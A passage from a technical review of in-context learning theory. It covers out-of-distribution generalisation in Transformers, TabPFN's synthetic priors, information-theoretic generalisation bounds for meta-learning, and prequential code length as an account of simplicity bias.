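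When φ was below about 120°, the networks were accurate only in the region covered by training. From about 120° upwards, error was low everywhere, even 175° from the pole. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°. The threshold was about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

A Bayesian predictor with the training prior would fail here. If training stops at 120° and the new task lies at 175°, the nearest vector with any prior weight is 55° away. Using that vector gives a squared error of about 0.85, only slightly better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. The networks must therefore have had a broader bias than the training prior, as networks did beyond Raventós and colleagues' threshold.

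It is less clear how far these networks really extrapolated. In ten dimensions, vectors within 120° of the pole make up about 94% of the sphere, and those within 135° make up more than 99%. Once φ exceeds 90°, the training region also contains the exact opposite of every excluded vector, so a network that reverses its predictions when all the labels in the prompt change sign would handle the excluded tasks automatically. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the 120° region is only 75% of the sphere, yet the change occurred at about the same angle.

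Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying both φ and the number of tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks generally failed on new tasks from anywhere on the sphere. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region succeeded inside it but failed outside, and only networks trained on many widely spread tasks succeeded across the sphere. With short prompts, however, the specialised networks beat ordinary least squares on new tasks from their training region, so the narrower bias is better if future tasks come from there.

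In a related case, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove that a single layer of linear attention can handle task vectors at any angle between the subspaces used in training, including angles that had zero probability in training. Suppose half the training vectors point east or west and half point north or south. No training vector points north-east, but such a vector is a combination of the two kinds, and the model can handle it. If the training vectors instead come from a single bell curve confined to one subspace, the error depends on the angle between the new vectors and that subspace. Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-2-style Transformers behave the same way.

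A new task that combines known directions is thus much easier than one in an entirely new direction. Goddard and colleagues cite a study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which Transformers failed on test vectors perpendicular to all the training vectors. The training tasks provide no information about the new weights in this case, and only a bias that treats all directions alike could help.

### Shifted inputs and new kinds of function

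The inputs can also change while the task stays the same. According to Goddard and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found that Transformers fail under such shifts. The exact Bayesian predictor would not need retraining, because the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and its formula applies to any inputs. A trained network only approximates that predictor, and Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the extra error grows with the size of the shift, so it allows large errors. Goddard and colleagues suspect that those Transformers had seen too narrow a range of inputs in training. In their own experiment, more varied training inputs eventually improved accuracy on shifted inputs, though the results were noisy.

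A new kind of function is a harder test. Goddard and colleagues report that when Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and labels, Transformers largely failed, even after training on diverse tasks. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) similarly finds, using simulated and real data, that Transformers generalise within a task and within a type of problem but fail when the type of problem changes.

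Its experiments on combinations of functions help separate selection from composition. A network that has seen sine curves in some prompts and parabolas in others can succeed on a new sine curve by selecting the right family and estimating its parameters. A sum of a sine curve and a parabola belongs to neither family, so selection is not enough. Training on many families of functions did not teach the networks to learn combinations of them from examples, but training on one specific combination did, and the networks then handled unseen combinations of the same functions.

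The successful networks generalised to combinations that were not in their training data, but they had already met the component functions and had practised combining functions. Similarly, in Kwon and colleagues' result, training supplied the components and the network's own bias let it generalise to mixtures of them. Neither result shows that a network can infer a component absent from its training from a few examples.

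### Choosing a prior by generating tables

If training tasks shape the prior, a designer can choose the prior by writing a program that generates tasks. The best-known example is TabPFN, a Transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented its second version. TabPFN's prompt contains the labelled rows of a table and a row whose label it must predict.

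According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to clustering, TabPFN's training used about 130 million synthetic datasets and no real ones. The generator draws them from *structural causal models*. Such a model is a set of variables in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. A toy generator of this kind could work as follows:

1. Choose a random causal structure, for example one in which A affects B, and both affect C.
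2. Choose random functions, such as B = A² + noise, with C equal to "yes" when A + B exceeds 1.
3. For each row, draw a value of A and the noise, then calculate B and C.
4. Pick a column to predict, say B, and show the network the other columns with some of the B values filled in.

The next table has a different structure and different functions, so the network cannot rely on any one rule. To predict well, it must infer from the completed rows what sort of relation produced them. TabPFN's actual generator is much richer, with columns that interact nonlinearly, noise of varying size, and mixtures of numbers and categories. The aim is to approximate the posterior predictive distribution over all the tables the generator could produce.

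Each of these choices is an inductive assumption about real tables. Testing whether the generator is a good prior therefore requires real tables, since synthetic ones can show only whether the network has learned the generator. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, a study of antibody classification, describes TabPFN's performance as state of the art on small tables. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that conventional methods performed as well as the pretrained ones in medicine.

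Dataset size is another limit. The antibody study included TabPFN as a baseline but left it out of one task with 813,878 training items, because this was far beyond the model's intended range. An in-context learner has to take the labelled rows as part of its input, whereas a conventional model can work through a large table in batches and store what it learns in its weights.

*Use What You Know* (2026) argues that existing generators for tabular models also limit the kinds of question a model can answer, because they do not directly supply data on *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable by hand. Suppose two measurements, A and B, are correlated. A could cause B, or B could cause A, and the table of observations might look identical in both cases. Forcing A to a new value changes B only if A is the cause. A network trained only on passive observations is not trained to tell these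 cases apart, however many tables it sees.

They therefore wrote a generator that can produce both observations and interventions. To check that it was also a reasonable prior for ordinary prediction, they trained a network on 3.2 million of its datasets and tested it on 13 real regression tables with up to 1,000 training rows each. This test can support using the prior for ordinary prediction, but showing that the generator's assumptions about interventions are right would require data from real interventions.

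## Generalisation bounds from mutual information

A network trained on too few tasks can do well on those tasks and badly on new ones. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on this difference in advance. One family of bounds bases the limit on how much information a learner's output contains about the particular data it received.

### Overfitting requires memory

Suppose a learner returns the same function whatever its data. Its training examples are then no different from fresh ones, so on average its training error equals its error on new data. A learner can overfit only if its output depends on accidents of the sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turn this observation into an inequality. A learner receives a sample S of n independent examples and returns a function W, possibly with some randomness.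 Then

|average generalisation gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S; W) / n).

I(S; W) is the mutual information between the sample and the returned function, in nats. The number σ limits how widely the loss of any fixed function varies between examples. The loss must be *σ-sub-Gaussian*, which means that for every number λ, the average of e^(λ(loss − mean loss)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with σ = 1/2, and the bound becomes √(I(S; W)/(2n)). If the returned function contains 100 nats of information about 10,000 examples, the average gap is therefore at most about 0.07.

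The proof compares W's average loss on the sample it was trained on, which is the training error, with its average loss on an independent sample of the same size, which equals the true error in expectation. Let Δ be the difference between these two average losses.

1. In the first case S and W are linked, and in the second they are independent. The KL divergence from the linked distribution to the independent one is I(S; W), by definition.
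2. For any function f and any λ, this divergence is at least the average of λf in the linked case minus the logarithm of the average of e^(λf) in the independent case. Take f to be the average loss over the n examples.
3. An average of n independent losses is σ/√n-sub-Gaussian. Hence I ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/2n. Setting λ = nΔ/σ² gives I ≥ nΔ²/2σ², and solving for Δ gives the bound.

The bound can be nearly tight for a learner with a single training example. If each label is a fair coin toss and the learner always predicts the one label it saw, its output has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of mutual information with the training example. The training error is 0 and the true error is 1/2, so the gap between them is 1/2, while the bound on that gap is 0.59.

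A learner that chooses among k functions can retain at most ln k nats of information about its sample. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this bounds the generalisation gap by 0.026, the same as the earlier guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. But the mutual information can be far below ln k, because it also depends on the algorithm and the data distribution. A learner with a very large hypothesis class has a small gap if nearly every sample leads it to the same function. The VC dimension does not reflect this, because it depends only on the class.

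The inequality applies to the average over all samples the learner might have received, and a guarantee for a single run requires many more examples. For a learner that retains 100 nats of information about its sample, Xu and Raginsky's theorem on single runs requires about 2 million examples to guarantee a generalisation gap below 0.1 with 99% confidence.

### When the information is infinite or unknown

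Neural networks have real-valued weights. If the data are also continuous and the learner uses no randomness, the weights generally identify the sample exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the mutual information is then infinite, which makes the bound useless.

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) instead uses the information that the output contains about each example separately. Suppose the learner returns the mean of 10,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve. The mean has infinite mutual information with the whole sample but only about 0.00005 nats with any one number. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is the average of √(I/2) over the examples, where I is the mutual information between the output and one example. Here the bound is 0.005.

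*Conditional mutual information* (CMI), which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced in 2020, also avoids the infinity. In their setup, n pairs of examples are drawn, and a coin toss for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. The CMI, I, is the amount of information the learner's output gives about the tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. Each toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so I cannot exceed 0.69n. For a loss between 0 and 1, applying the previous proof to the tosses bounds the gap by √(2I/n). If the output reveals 0.01 nats per toss, roughly enough to guess 57% of them correctly, the gap is at most 0.14. If the output reveals every toss, the bound is 1.18, which is finite but no help because the gap can never exceed 1.

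A network may also store details of its data in ways that never affect its predictions. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) therefore uses the information that the losses contain about the tosses. Once the data are fixed, the learner's output determines the losses, so the losses cannot contain more information about the tosses than the output does. The proof applies this idea twice, first to the examples within a task and then to the choice of tasks.

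A further problem is that nobody can calculate I(S; W) without knowing the source of the data. *PAC-Bayes* bounds replace it with the KL divergence from the learner's output distribution, given the sample, to a prior Q fixed before the data arrive. Averaged over samples, this divergence equals

I(S; W) + KL divergence from the learner's overall output distribution to Q.

The expected divergence between the posterior and the prior is never smaller than the mutual information, and the difference grows as the prior gets worse. If the learner keeps 100 nats of information about the sample and the prior adds 400, the bound for 10,000 examples rises from 0.07 to 0.16. However, a developer can compute the divergence for the sample at hand.

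### What the shared learner keeps and what each task keeps

When several algorithms use the same data in turn, the information they extract adds up. In Xu and Raginsky's example of selecting a model and then training it on the same dataset, the total is the information in the choice of model plus the information in the trained weights given that choice.

Meta-learning has the same two parts. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, consider N training tasks with m examples each, where the tasks are drawn independently from one task distribution, as in Baxter's environment. The meta-learner chooses shared settings U in the outer loop, and a base learner finds a solution W for one task in the inner loop. In one of their illustrations, W minimises the training loss plus a penalty on its squared distance from U, which pulls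 every task's solution towards U.

The bound depends on how the meta-learner scores its settings. If it keeps separate validation examples within each task, the validation loss is an unbiased estimate of how well W does on that task. The only remaining source of a gap is the finite number of tasks:

|average meta-generalisation gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(U; all training data) / N).

If it scores each solution on the same examples that produced it, there is a second term, averaged over tasks:

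√(2δ² I(W; the task's examples) / m).

Here σ refers to the average training loss on a task, and δ to the loss on single examples. Both are 1/2 when the loss lies between 0 and 1.

Both terms can be bounded in the 19-hour clock example. Suppose U selects one of the 19¹⁷ classes formed by adding a fixed function to every straight line, and W is one of the 361 members of that class. U can contain at most 17 ln 19 = 50.1 nats of information, and W at most 5.9 nats. The table gives the resulting limits on the gap in error rate.

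| Tasks | Examples per task | Shared-settings term | Within-task term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Fifty tasks with 2,000 examples each and 5,000 tasks with 20 each both contain 100,000 examples, but the two error terms add up to 0.75 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Using separate validation examples removes the second term, leaving 0.71 and 0.07. More examples of the same 50 tasks cannot lower the first term, because they provide no information about tasks the learner has not met.

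The figure of 50.1 nats is only an upper limit. If every task in the environment is a straight line, the meta-learner selects the class of lines whichever tasks it receives, so U contains no information about its sample and the true bound on the first term is zero. But a developer who has seen 50 lines cannot determine this from the data, because the mutual information depends on the task distribution, including tasks the environment could have supplied but did not.

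### A disagreement about the number of examples

Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, reach a more optimistic result. They treat the shared settings and all n task solutions as a single output, and prove the bound for this output in one step:

|average meta-generalisation gap| ≤ √(2σ² [I(U; all data) + Σ I(Wᵢ; Sᵢ | U)] / nm),

where Sᵢ holds the m examples of task i. Both kinds of information are now divided by the total number of examples. For 50 clock tasks with 2,000 examples each, the bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.75 from Jose and Simeone's formula. Chen and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed number of tasks, the whole bound goes to zero as the number of examples per task grows.

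A variant of the coin example shows that this can't hold in general. Let each task have a constant label, 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss. The meta-learner sees a single task with 1,000 examples and sets U to its label. The base learner ignores the new task's data and always predicts U. Training error is 0 and the average error on new tasks is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. U contains 0.69 nats of information about the training data, so Chen and colleagues' formula wrongly limits the gap to 0.02. Jose and Simeone's formula gives a limit of 0.59.

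The problem is in the step corresponding to step 3 of the earlier proof, where Chen and colleagues take the average of all nm losses to be σ/√(nm)-sub-Gaussian. This is correct if all the losses are independent, but losses on examples from the same task may not be. For instance, 1,000 copies of one label are no more informative about other tasks than a single copy. The step is harmless when a fixed solution does about equally well on every task, but then a meta-learner has little to learn.

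Their reason for expecting the gap to vanish still holds for many learners. If a new task also comes with a very large number of examples, a sensible base learner can solve it from those examples alone, and the shared settings hardly matter. The base learner in the counterexample fails because it doesn't use those examples. In few-shot learning, a new task may come with only one or five examples per category, so a base learner can't rely on them alone.

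The decomposition does not depend on the disputed denominator, and it shows how shared settings can help. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, conditioning on U does not increase the information that a solution contains about its examples. In the clock example, a learner that chooses among all polynomials of degree three or less may retain up to 11.8 nats per task. If U already restricts the choice to straight lines, 5.9 nats are enough.

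### How close the bounds come in experiments

PAC-Bayes bounds for meta-learning use two levels of priors: a *hyper-prior* over the shared settings and, for each setting, a prior over task solutions. Jose and Simeone credit notable bounds of this kind to Pentina and Lampert (2014) and to Amit and Meir (2018). Amit and Meir's bound and Jose and Simeone's both scale roughly as 1/√N + 1/√m, where N is the number of tasks and m is the number of examples. In practice, Amit and Meir approximated the distribution of each weight with a separate Gaussian and trained the network to minimise the training loss plus the bound. Chen and colleagues describe this method as requiring a lot of computation.

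Chen and colleagues avoid this approximation by adding noise to MAML, a method in which U is a set of starting weights adapted to each task with a few gradient steps. Random noise at every step makes individual examples harder to recover from the output and keeps the mutual information finite. They split each task's data into a training part and a validation part, and the bound measures how much the output reveals about the validation part when the training part is known. The bound grows with *gradient incoherence*, the squared difference between the gradient on all of a task's examples and the gradient on the training part alone. If the two gradients are nearly equal, the validation examples have had little influence on the weights.

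In a synthetic problem, the new bound was 10 to 100 times lower than a standard bound based on the size of the gradients. Each of the 20,000 tasks was to estimate a point in the plane from up to 16 noisy observations. Both the new bound and the actual generalisation gap were largest in the least stable setting, where the base learner trained on one observation per task.

They then tested the algorithm on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each, where each task was to tell five characters apart. The new bound was lower than the gradient-size bound when 8 or 15 of the 16 available drawings were used for training, but about the same when only one was. The part of the new bound due to task solutions was larger than the part due to shared settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling a network's internal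 values, reduced the new bound's advantage.

Chen and colleagues describe their bound as non-vacuous for deep few-shot learning, meaning that it rules out some possible generalisation gaps. But the improvement "by orders of magnitude" is over another bound, so theirs could still be well above the true gap. They also count every combination of five characters from the 1,200 training characters as a training task, which gives about 20 trillion tasks. These tasks overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 20 trillion independent draws, and dividing by their number would make any bound look much tighter than the evidence warrants.

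Jose and Simeone acknowledge that because their bounds hold for arbitrary learners, they are generally no tighter than bounds designed for one specific method. They present the bounds as a guide to how many tasks and examples a meta-learner needs before its training loss becomes a reliable estimate of its loss on new tasks.

### A small gap can accompany a large error

None of these results contradicts the No Free Lunch theorem, because they bound the generalisation gap but not the training error. Like the VC dimension, the information bound does not distinguish the straight lines on the clock from the 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². A learner that chooses within either class retains at most 5.9 nats of information about its training data, so with 1,000 independent examples its average gap is at most 0.054, even if no function in the class is close to the true one.

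To bound the error itself, one has to add something about which functions are likely. Xu and Raginsky do this for the *Gibbs algorithm*, which draws a function w at random with probability proportional to Q(w) e^(−β × training loss of w). Q is a prior, and β sets how strongly the data count. For a countable set of functions and a loss between 0 and 1,

expected error ≤ error of the best function + (1/β) ln(1/Q(best function)) + β/2n.

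The last term limits the gap, and the middle term grows as the prior probability of the best function falls. With 10,000 examples, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for the best function and β = 372, each of these terms is about 0.019, so the algorithm comes within 0.037 of the best function. If the prior probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the guarantee weakens to 0.21, even with the best choice of β. A uniform prior over all yes/no functions of 40 yes/no features makes ln(1/Q) about 760 billion nats, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything for any realistic dataset. This agrees with the No Free Lunch theorem. The formula quantifies how the prior affects the guarantee, but it is not evidence that a particular Q favours the right functions.

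Jeon, Lee, Lei and Van Roy (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, also work with the error itself. They divide it into an irreducible part, a part due to learning what tasks have in common, and a part due to learning the individual task. The chain rule for mutual information leads directly to this division. Let ψ stand for whatever the tasks share, and θᵢ for the remaining details of task i. There are N tasks with m labels each, and a Bayesian predictor with the correct prior forecasts every label from all the data before it. Its expected total log loss is the entropy of the labels. Splitting the entropy into noise and information about ψ and θᵢ, and dividing by Nm, gives

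average log loss = noise + I(ψ; all data) / Nm + I(θᵢ; data of task i | ψ) / m.

In the clock example, let ψ be one of the 19¹⁷ classes, chosen at random, and let θᵢ be a member of that class. The labels have no noise. With 50 tasks of 20 examples each, the second term is at most 0.05 nats per label and the third at most 0.29, for a total of at most 0.34. Guessing gives a loss of 2.94 nats per label. Even with unlimited tasks, the bound of 0.29 on the third term would remain, because the learner must still identify each new function from its own labels.

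In this formula, information about ψ is divided by the total number of examples, although the same division failed in the bound on the gap. It works here because the average covers both early and late predictions. A Bayesian predictor that has seen few tasks can still learn each one from its own examples, and over 2,000 labels its early mistakes make up a small share of the total. The average is therefore a poor guide to performance on the third label of a new task, where knowledge of ψ matters most. In Wakayama and Suzuki's error bound, by contrast, longer prompts leave the 1/N term unchanged.

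The equation holds exactly whenever tasks follow the assumed prior, even if generalisation is impossible. For example, if each task is a uniformly random function, tasks share no structure, and the loss on each new label is the full 2.94 nats. A wrong prior adds the usual KL divergence to the loss.

### The cost of a change in tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term for test tasks that come from a different distribution. For ordinary prediction tasks, the difference between average training loss and average loss in the test environment is at most

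√(2σ² D) + √(2σ² I(θ; all data) / nm) + √(2σ² Σ I(Wᵢ; Zᵢ | θ) / nm).

Here θ is the shared settings, Zᵢ is the data of training task i, and D is the KL divergence from the distribution of examples in a training task to the distribution in a test task. The last two terms have the same denominator as Chen and colleagues' bound and are open to the same objection. The first term has no denominator, so collecting more training data does not reduce it.

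For the network trained on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads and tested on a fair one, D is 0.19 nats per flip. If the loss is the fraction of wrong guesses, the shift term is 0.31. A learner that always predicts the more common face of its training coin is wrong 20% of the time in training and 50% of the time on the fair coin, so its loss rises by 0.30, almost as much as the bound allows.

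KL divergence is not symmetric, which produces odd results in other cases. If the training coin is fair and the test coin always lands heads, D is infinite because the training coin sometimes lands tails and the test coin never does. Yet this change may not be hard for a learner that has seen many heads. The bound in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning* (2021) instead uses the divergence of each task, training and new, from a third, reference distribution. If the reference is an equal mixture of the two, neither divergence can exceed about 0.69 nats.

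Training on a broad range of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it often leads to the same infinity, so Liu derives a separate bound for that case using pairs and coin tosses, as in CMI. This bound sums a contribution from each of n training pairs and divides the total by the number of training tasks of the target kind. Liu warns that the bound may worsen if n grows while the number of those tasks stays fixed. But under the theorem's definitions, a pair with no task of the target kind contributes nothing to the sum, so irrelevant tasks can raise the bound only indirectly, by changing the shared settings. The bounded quantity is a difference between training losses on paired datasets, so it measures sensitivity to the data more than error on new examples.

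In *reinforcement learning*, a learner chooses actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A task consists of starting states, rules for what follows each action, and rewards. Rewards k steps ahead count γᵏ times as much as immediate ones, so if each reward is at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The shift term in Liu's bound becomes √(2D)/(1 − γ), where D now compares whole tasks. Liu also shows that

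D ≤ divergence of starting states + number of steps × largest divergence of transitions and rewards at any step.

Suppose a robot trained on one floor has to work on a slightly more slippery one. Only the transitions change, by at most 0.0002 nats per step, so D is at most 0.02 over 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the term allows a loss of 20 points out of a possible 100. Separating the sources of change is an advantage over earlier PAC-Bayes work on meta-reinforcement learning, which, as Liu notes, compared whole environments by a single distance.

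More training tasks only partly shrink the remaining terms. The information about the shared settings is divided over n tasks, but the information each policy contains about its own task does not shrink, so Liu's bound stays above zero even with unlimited tasks and no shift. To estimate D, a developer needs either data from the new environment or an assumption about how it will differ from the old one.

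## Next-token prediction as data compression

A code length adds up the log loss on each item from the first prediction to the last, so unlike the bounds on the generalisation gap, it includes every error. *Prequential coding* turns any learning algorithm into a code of this kind, and training a sequence model minimises the length of that code. Elmoznino and colleagues use this to argue that in-context learning favours simple explanations, in line with Occam's razor. The training loss corresponds exactly to the code length, but the simplicity is relative to what the trained network already contains.

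### A code that never sends the model

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes the procedure with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same list of inputs, such as images, but only Alice has the labels. They agree beforehand on a learning algorithm T, including its starting point and any random numbers it will use.

1. Alice encodes the first label with a fixed forecast, such as equal probabilities for all labels, and Bob decodes it.
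2. Both train a model on the first labelled example. Their models are identical, because they use the same algorithm and the same random numbers.
3. Alice encodes the second label with the model's forecast. Bob has the same forecast, so he can decode the label.
4. Both retrain on the two examples, Alice encodes the third label, and they continue to the end of the list.

The *prequential code length* of a dataset D, written L(D; T), is the total log loss from predicting each item with the model that T fits to the earlier items.

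Bob ends up with the trained model as well as the labels, although Alice never sends the weights. Instead, the poor early forecasts make her message longer, and those extra bits account for the model. For example, suppose a coin gives 800 heads in 1,000 flips. Encoding the flips takes 721.9 bits if the sender and receiver already know that the probability of heads is 0.8, and 726.9 bits if they use Laplace's rule to estimate it from the flips as they go. Blier and Ollivier interpret such a difference, here 5 bits, as the information about the data that the learned parameters contain.

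Retraining a neural network after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier retrained at intervals and encoded the labels in blocks. The table shows the number of kilobits needed to send the labels of two standard image collections.

| Code | MNIST (60,000 digits) | CIFAR10 (50,000 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, no learning | 199 | 166 |
| All weights at 32 bits each, labels not counted | Over 8,600 | Over 428,000 |
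| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Sending the weights in full takes far more bits than sending the labels without any model. A *variational code* shortens the message by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary, but the prequential code was still two to five times shorter. A network with millions of weights can therefore compress its data well if it learns quickly.

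Slow learning lengthens the total code even when the final model is good. On CIFAR10, the best network predicted new labels better than a baseline of equal probabilities after about 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 before its total code length fell below the baseline's. Blier and Ollivier reduced this extra length by switching between models as the data accumulated.

### Laplace's rule on eight-bit strings

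If a binary digit has appeared k times among the first n, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of appearing next. For the string 11111111, the rule gives the successive 1s probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so the string's code length is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The first digit contributes 1 bit and the last only 0.17.

Laplace's rule gives the four ones in 11110000 a joint probability of 1/5. The first zero has a probability of 1/6 and takes 2.58 bits to encode, and the other three have probabilities of 2/7, 3/8 and 4/9. The whole string has a probability of 1/630 and takes 9.30 bits, more than the 8 bits needed to send it uncompressed. Every eight-bit string with four ones, including 10101010, takes the same number of bits because Laplace's rule uses only the counts of ones and zeros, not their order.

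| Number of ones | Number of strings | Cost of each, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 3.17 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 6.17 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 7.98 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 8.98 |
| 4 | 70 | 9.30 |

Only 74 of the 256 strings take fewer than 8 bits, and the average over all of them is 8.63. No code can bring this average below 8, because it equals 8 bits plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the code's distribution, which cannot be negative. Always predicting 1/2 gives exactly 8 bits and no compression. This is the No Free Lunch theorem applied to code lengths, since a code that uses fewer than 8 bits on some strings must use more than 8 on others.

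A learner with different assumptions compresses different strings well. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each digit repeating the previous one. It encodes 11110000 in 5.2 bits but needs 24.3 for 10101010, and it averages 13.2 over all 256 eight-digit strings. We can't say which learner is better without knowing which strings to expect. If each string came from a coin whose probability of heads was uniformly random, Laplace's rule would average 6.88 bits, and no code could have a lower average.

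The same limit applies to neural networks. Image classifiers can fit random labels perfectly, but when Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST with random labels to minimise the variational code length, the code ended up as long as one that gives every label equal probability. The weights then contained no information about the labels.

### From code length to Occam's razor

Elmoznino and colleagues start from a different way to describe a dataset, the *two-part code*, which first describes a model and then encodes the data with that model's probabilities. If a distribution p produced a large dataset D, they argue, the shortest description takes this form:

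K(D) ≈ K(p) − log₂ p(D).

Ordinary training reduces only the second term. A learner that followed Occam's razor would minimise the sum, but nobody can compute K(p). In practice, people penalise large weights or restrict the model, hoping to keep K(p) low.

Prequential coding offers a way round the problem, because the cost of learning the model is already part of the total. A learner that fits needlessly complicated models takes longer to forecast well and so produces a longer code. The next step is to give the learner adjustable parameters φ and choose them to minimise the total code length over M tasks:

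L(D₁; T_φ) + L(D₂; T_φ) + … + L(D_M; T_φ).

Training a sequence model on next-token prediction already minimises prequential code length. The model predicts each item from the items before it, and its loss, the sum of the log losses on the actual items, matches that code length term by term. Its weights are φ, and it needs no retraining between items because one pass through the network produces the predictions at every position. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training jointly minimises the training error and the complexity of the model inferred from the prompt.

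The identity between log loss and code length is beyond dispute, and it agrees with the Bayesian account, in which the posterior predictive minimises the same loss. The step from a short code to a simple model is harder to justify.

### What the learner already contains

Alice and Bob need the same learner before they start. If Alice has to send it too, the guarantee is

L(D; T) + K(T) ≥ K(D),

up to a small constant. The same total limits the complexity of the learned model, because anyone who has T and the data can compute that model. Without K(T), however, the code length limits neither. A learner that is certain of the string 10110010 before seeing any of it encodes that string in 0 bits, but only because its own description contains the string.

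Elmoznino and colleagues state the full inequality in an appendix, and treat K(T) as negligible when the learner is a short program such as gradient descent. In in-context learning, however, the learner is a trained network, and its description includes the information pre-training stored in its weights. They address this by minimising the code length over many tasks, so that a learner can't succeed by memorising one dataset. If M tasks share one learner, its description adds only K(T)/M to the code length per task.

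This helps only if K(T) is small compared with the total. In their experiments, the main network has more than two million weights and trains on 10,000 tasks of 1,000 examples each. At 32 bits per weight, describing the network would take about 7 bits per training label. A label in Mastermind, one of their tasks, consists of two numbers from 0 to 8, so it takes at most 6.3 bits even without compression. The network's description could be much shorter, as trained networks often compress well, but the next-token loss contains no term for K(T) and so doesn't reward a shorter description. The argument therefore doesn't rule out networks that memorise their training tasks, as some of Raventós and colleagues' did.

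Even a learner that has not memorised individual tasks may favour functions that seem complicated to us. On the 19-hour clock, suppose one network trains on random straight lines and another on random cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each could reach the minimum code length for its tasks, 8.5 bits for the first two labels together and zero for the rest. After seeing examples at inputs 4, 8 and 11, the first network predicts 0 at input 0 and the second predicts 9. Both have minimised the same objective perfectly, so the objective does not explain why the first answer seems simpler to us.

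Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. Given a prior ν, we can design a code in which each object x takes about log₂(1/ν(x)) bits, so the objects that ν favours have the shortest descriptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) accept a version of this in a footnote to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They write that a model's description length depends on the learning algorithm, because the algorithm can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about the task.

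Alice and Bob could also avoid sending T by training it themselves on tasks that both already have. The message for a new dataset would then have length L(D; T), with nothing added to describe the learner. But this length measures the complexity of D for someone who knows the earlier tasks, and by the counting argument for sequences of tasks, those tasks give no reason to expect a short code for the next one. The code is short only if the new task resembles the old ones in a way that the learner has learned, so the compression argument relies on the same assumption as meta-learning.

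Elmoznino and colleagues nevertheless consider their account more general than the Bayesian one, because it does not need a task distribution. They object that Bayesians can explain any success on an unfamiliar task after the fact by saying the implicit prior must have had the right structure. They suggest instead that the learner may be biased towards, for example, combining familiar parts. This explanation has the advantage of pointing to the architecture and training procedure, which researchers can change and test. Until they do, however, such a bias is as easy to invent after the fact as a prior.

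### Training on new items or on old ones

To test the argument, Elmoznino and colleagues compared standard next-token training with a version designed to minimise only the training error. In this *past-token* version, the network reads a set of examples and must give the label of an input already among them. Both versions use the same architecture, which compresses the examples into a vector of 128 numbers before a second network sees the query, so the past-token network can't just look up the answer.

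They used three main families of tasks:

- Linear regression had three input variables and some noise.
- Sinusoidal regression used sums of three sine waves, whose frequencies were the same in every task and whose amplitudes varied.
- Mastermind, based on the board game, had a hidden code of eight digits with six possible values each. An example is a random guess, labelled with the number of digits in the right place and the number of correct digits regardless of place.

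After training, they measured the error on 100 new tasks from the same family. The two methods had the same error when the prompt contained many examples, but next-token training had lower error on all three families when it contained few. This advantage was small on linear regression and larger on the other two families, and it grew when sinusoidal tasks had more input variables.

These results agree with the theory, but a simpler explanation also fits them. Unlike a past-token network, a next-token network is trained to predict labels it has not seen, which is what the test measures. Hospedales and colleagues' outer loop uses validation examples for the same reason, without invoking compression. The comparison shows that the choice of query matters, but it can't show that the network is biased towards simple models as such.

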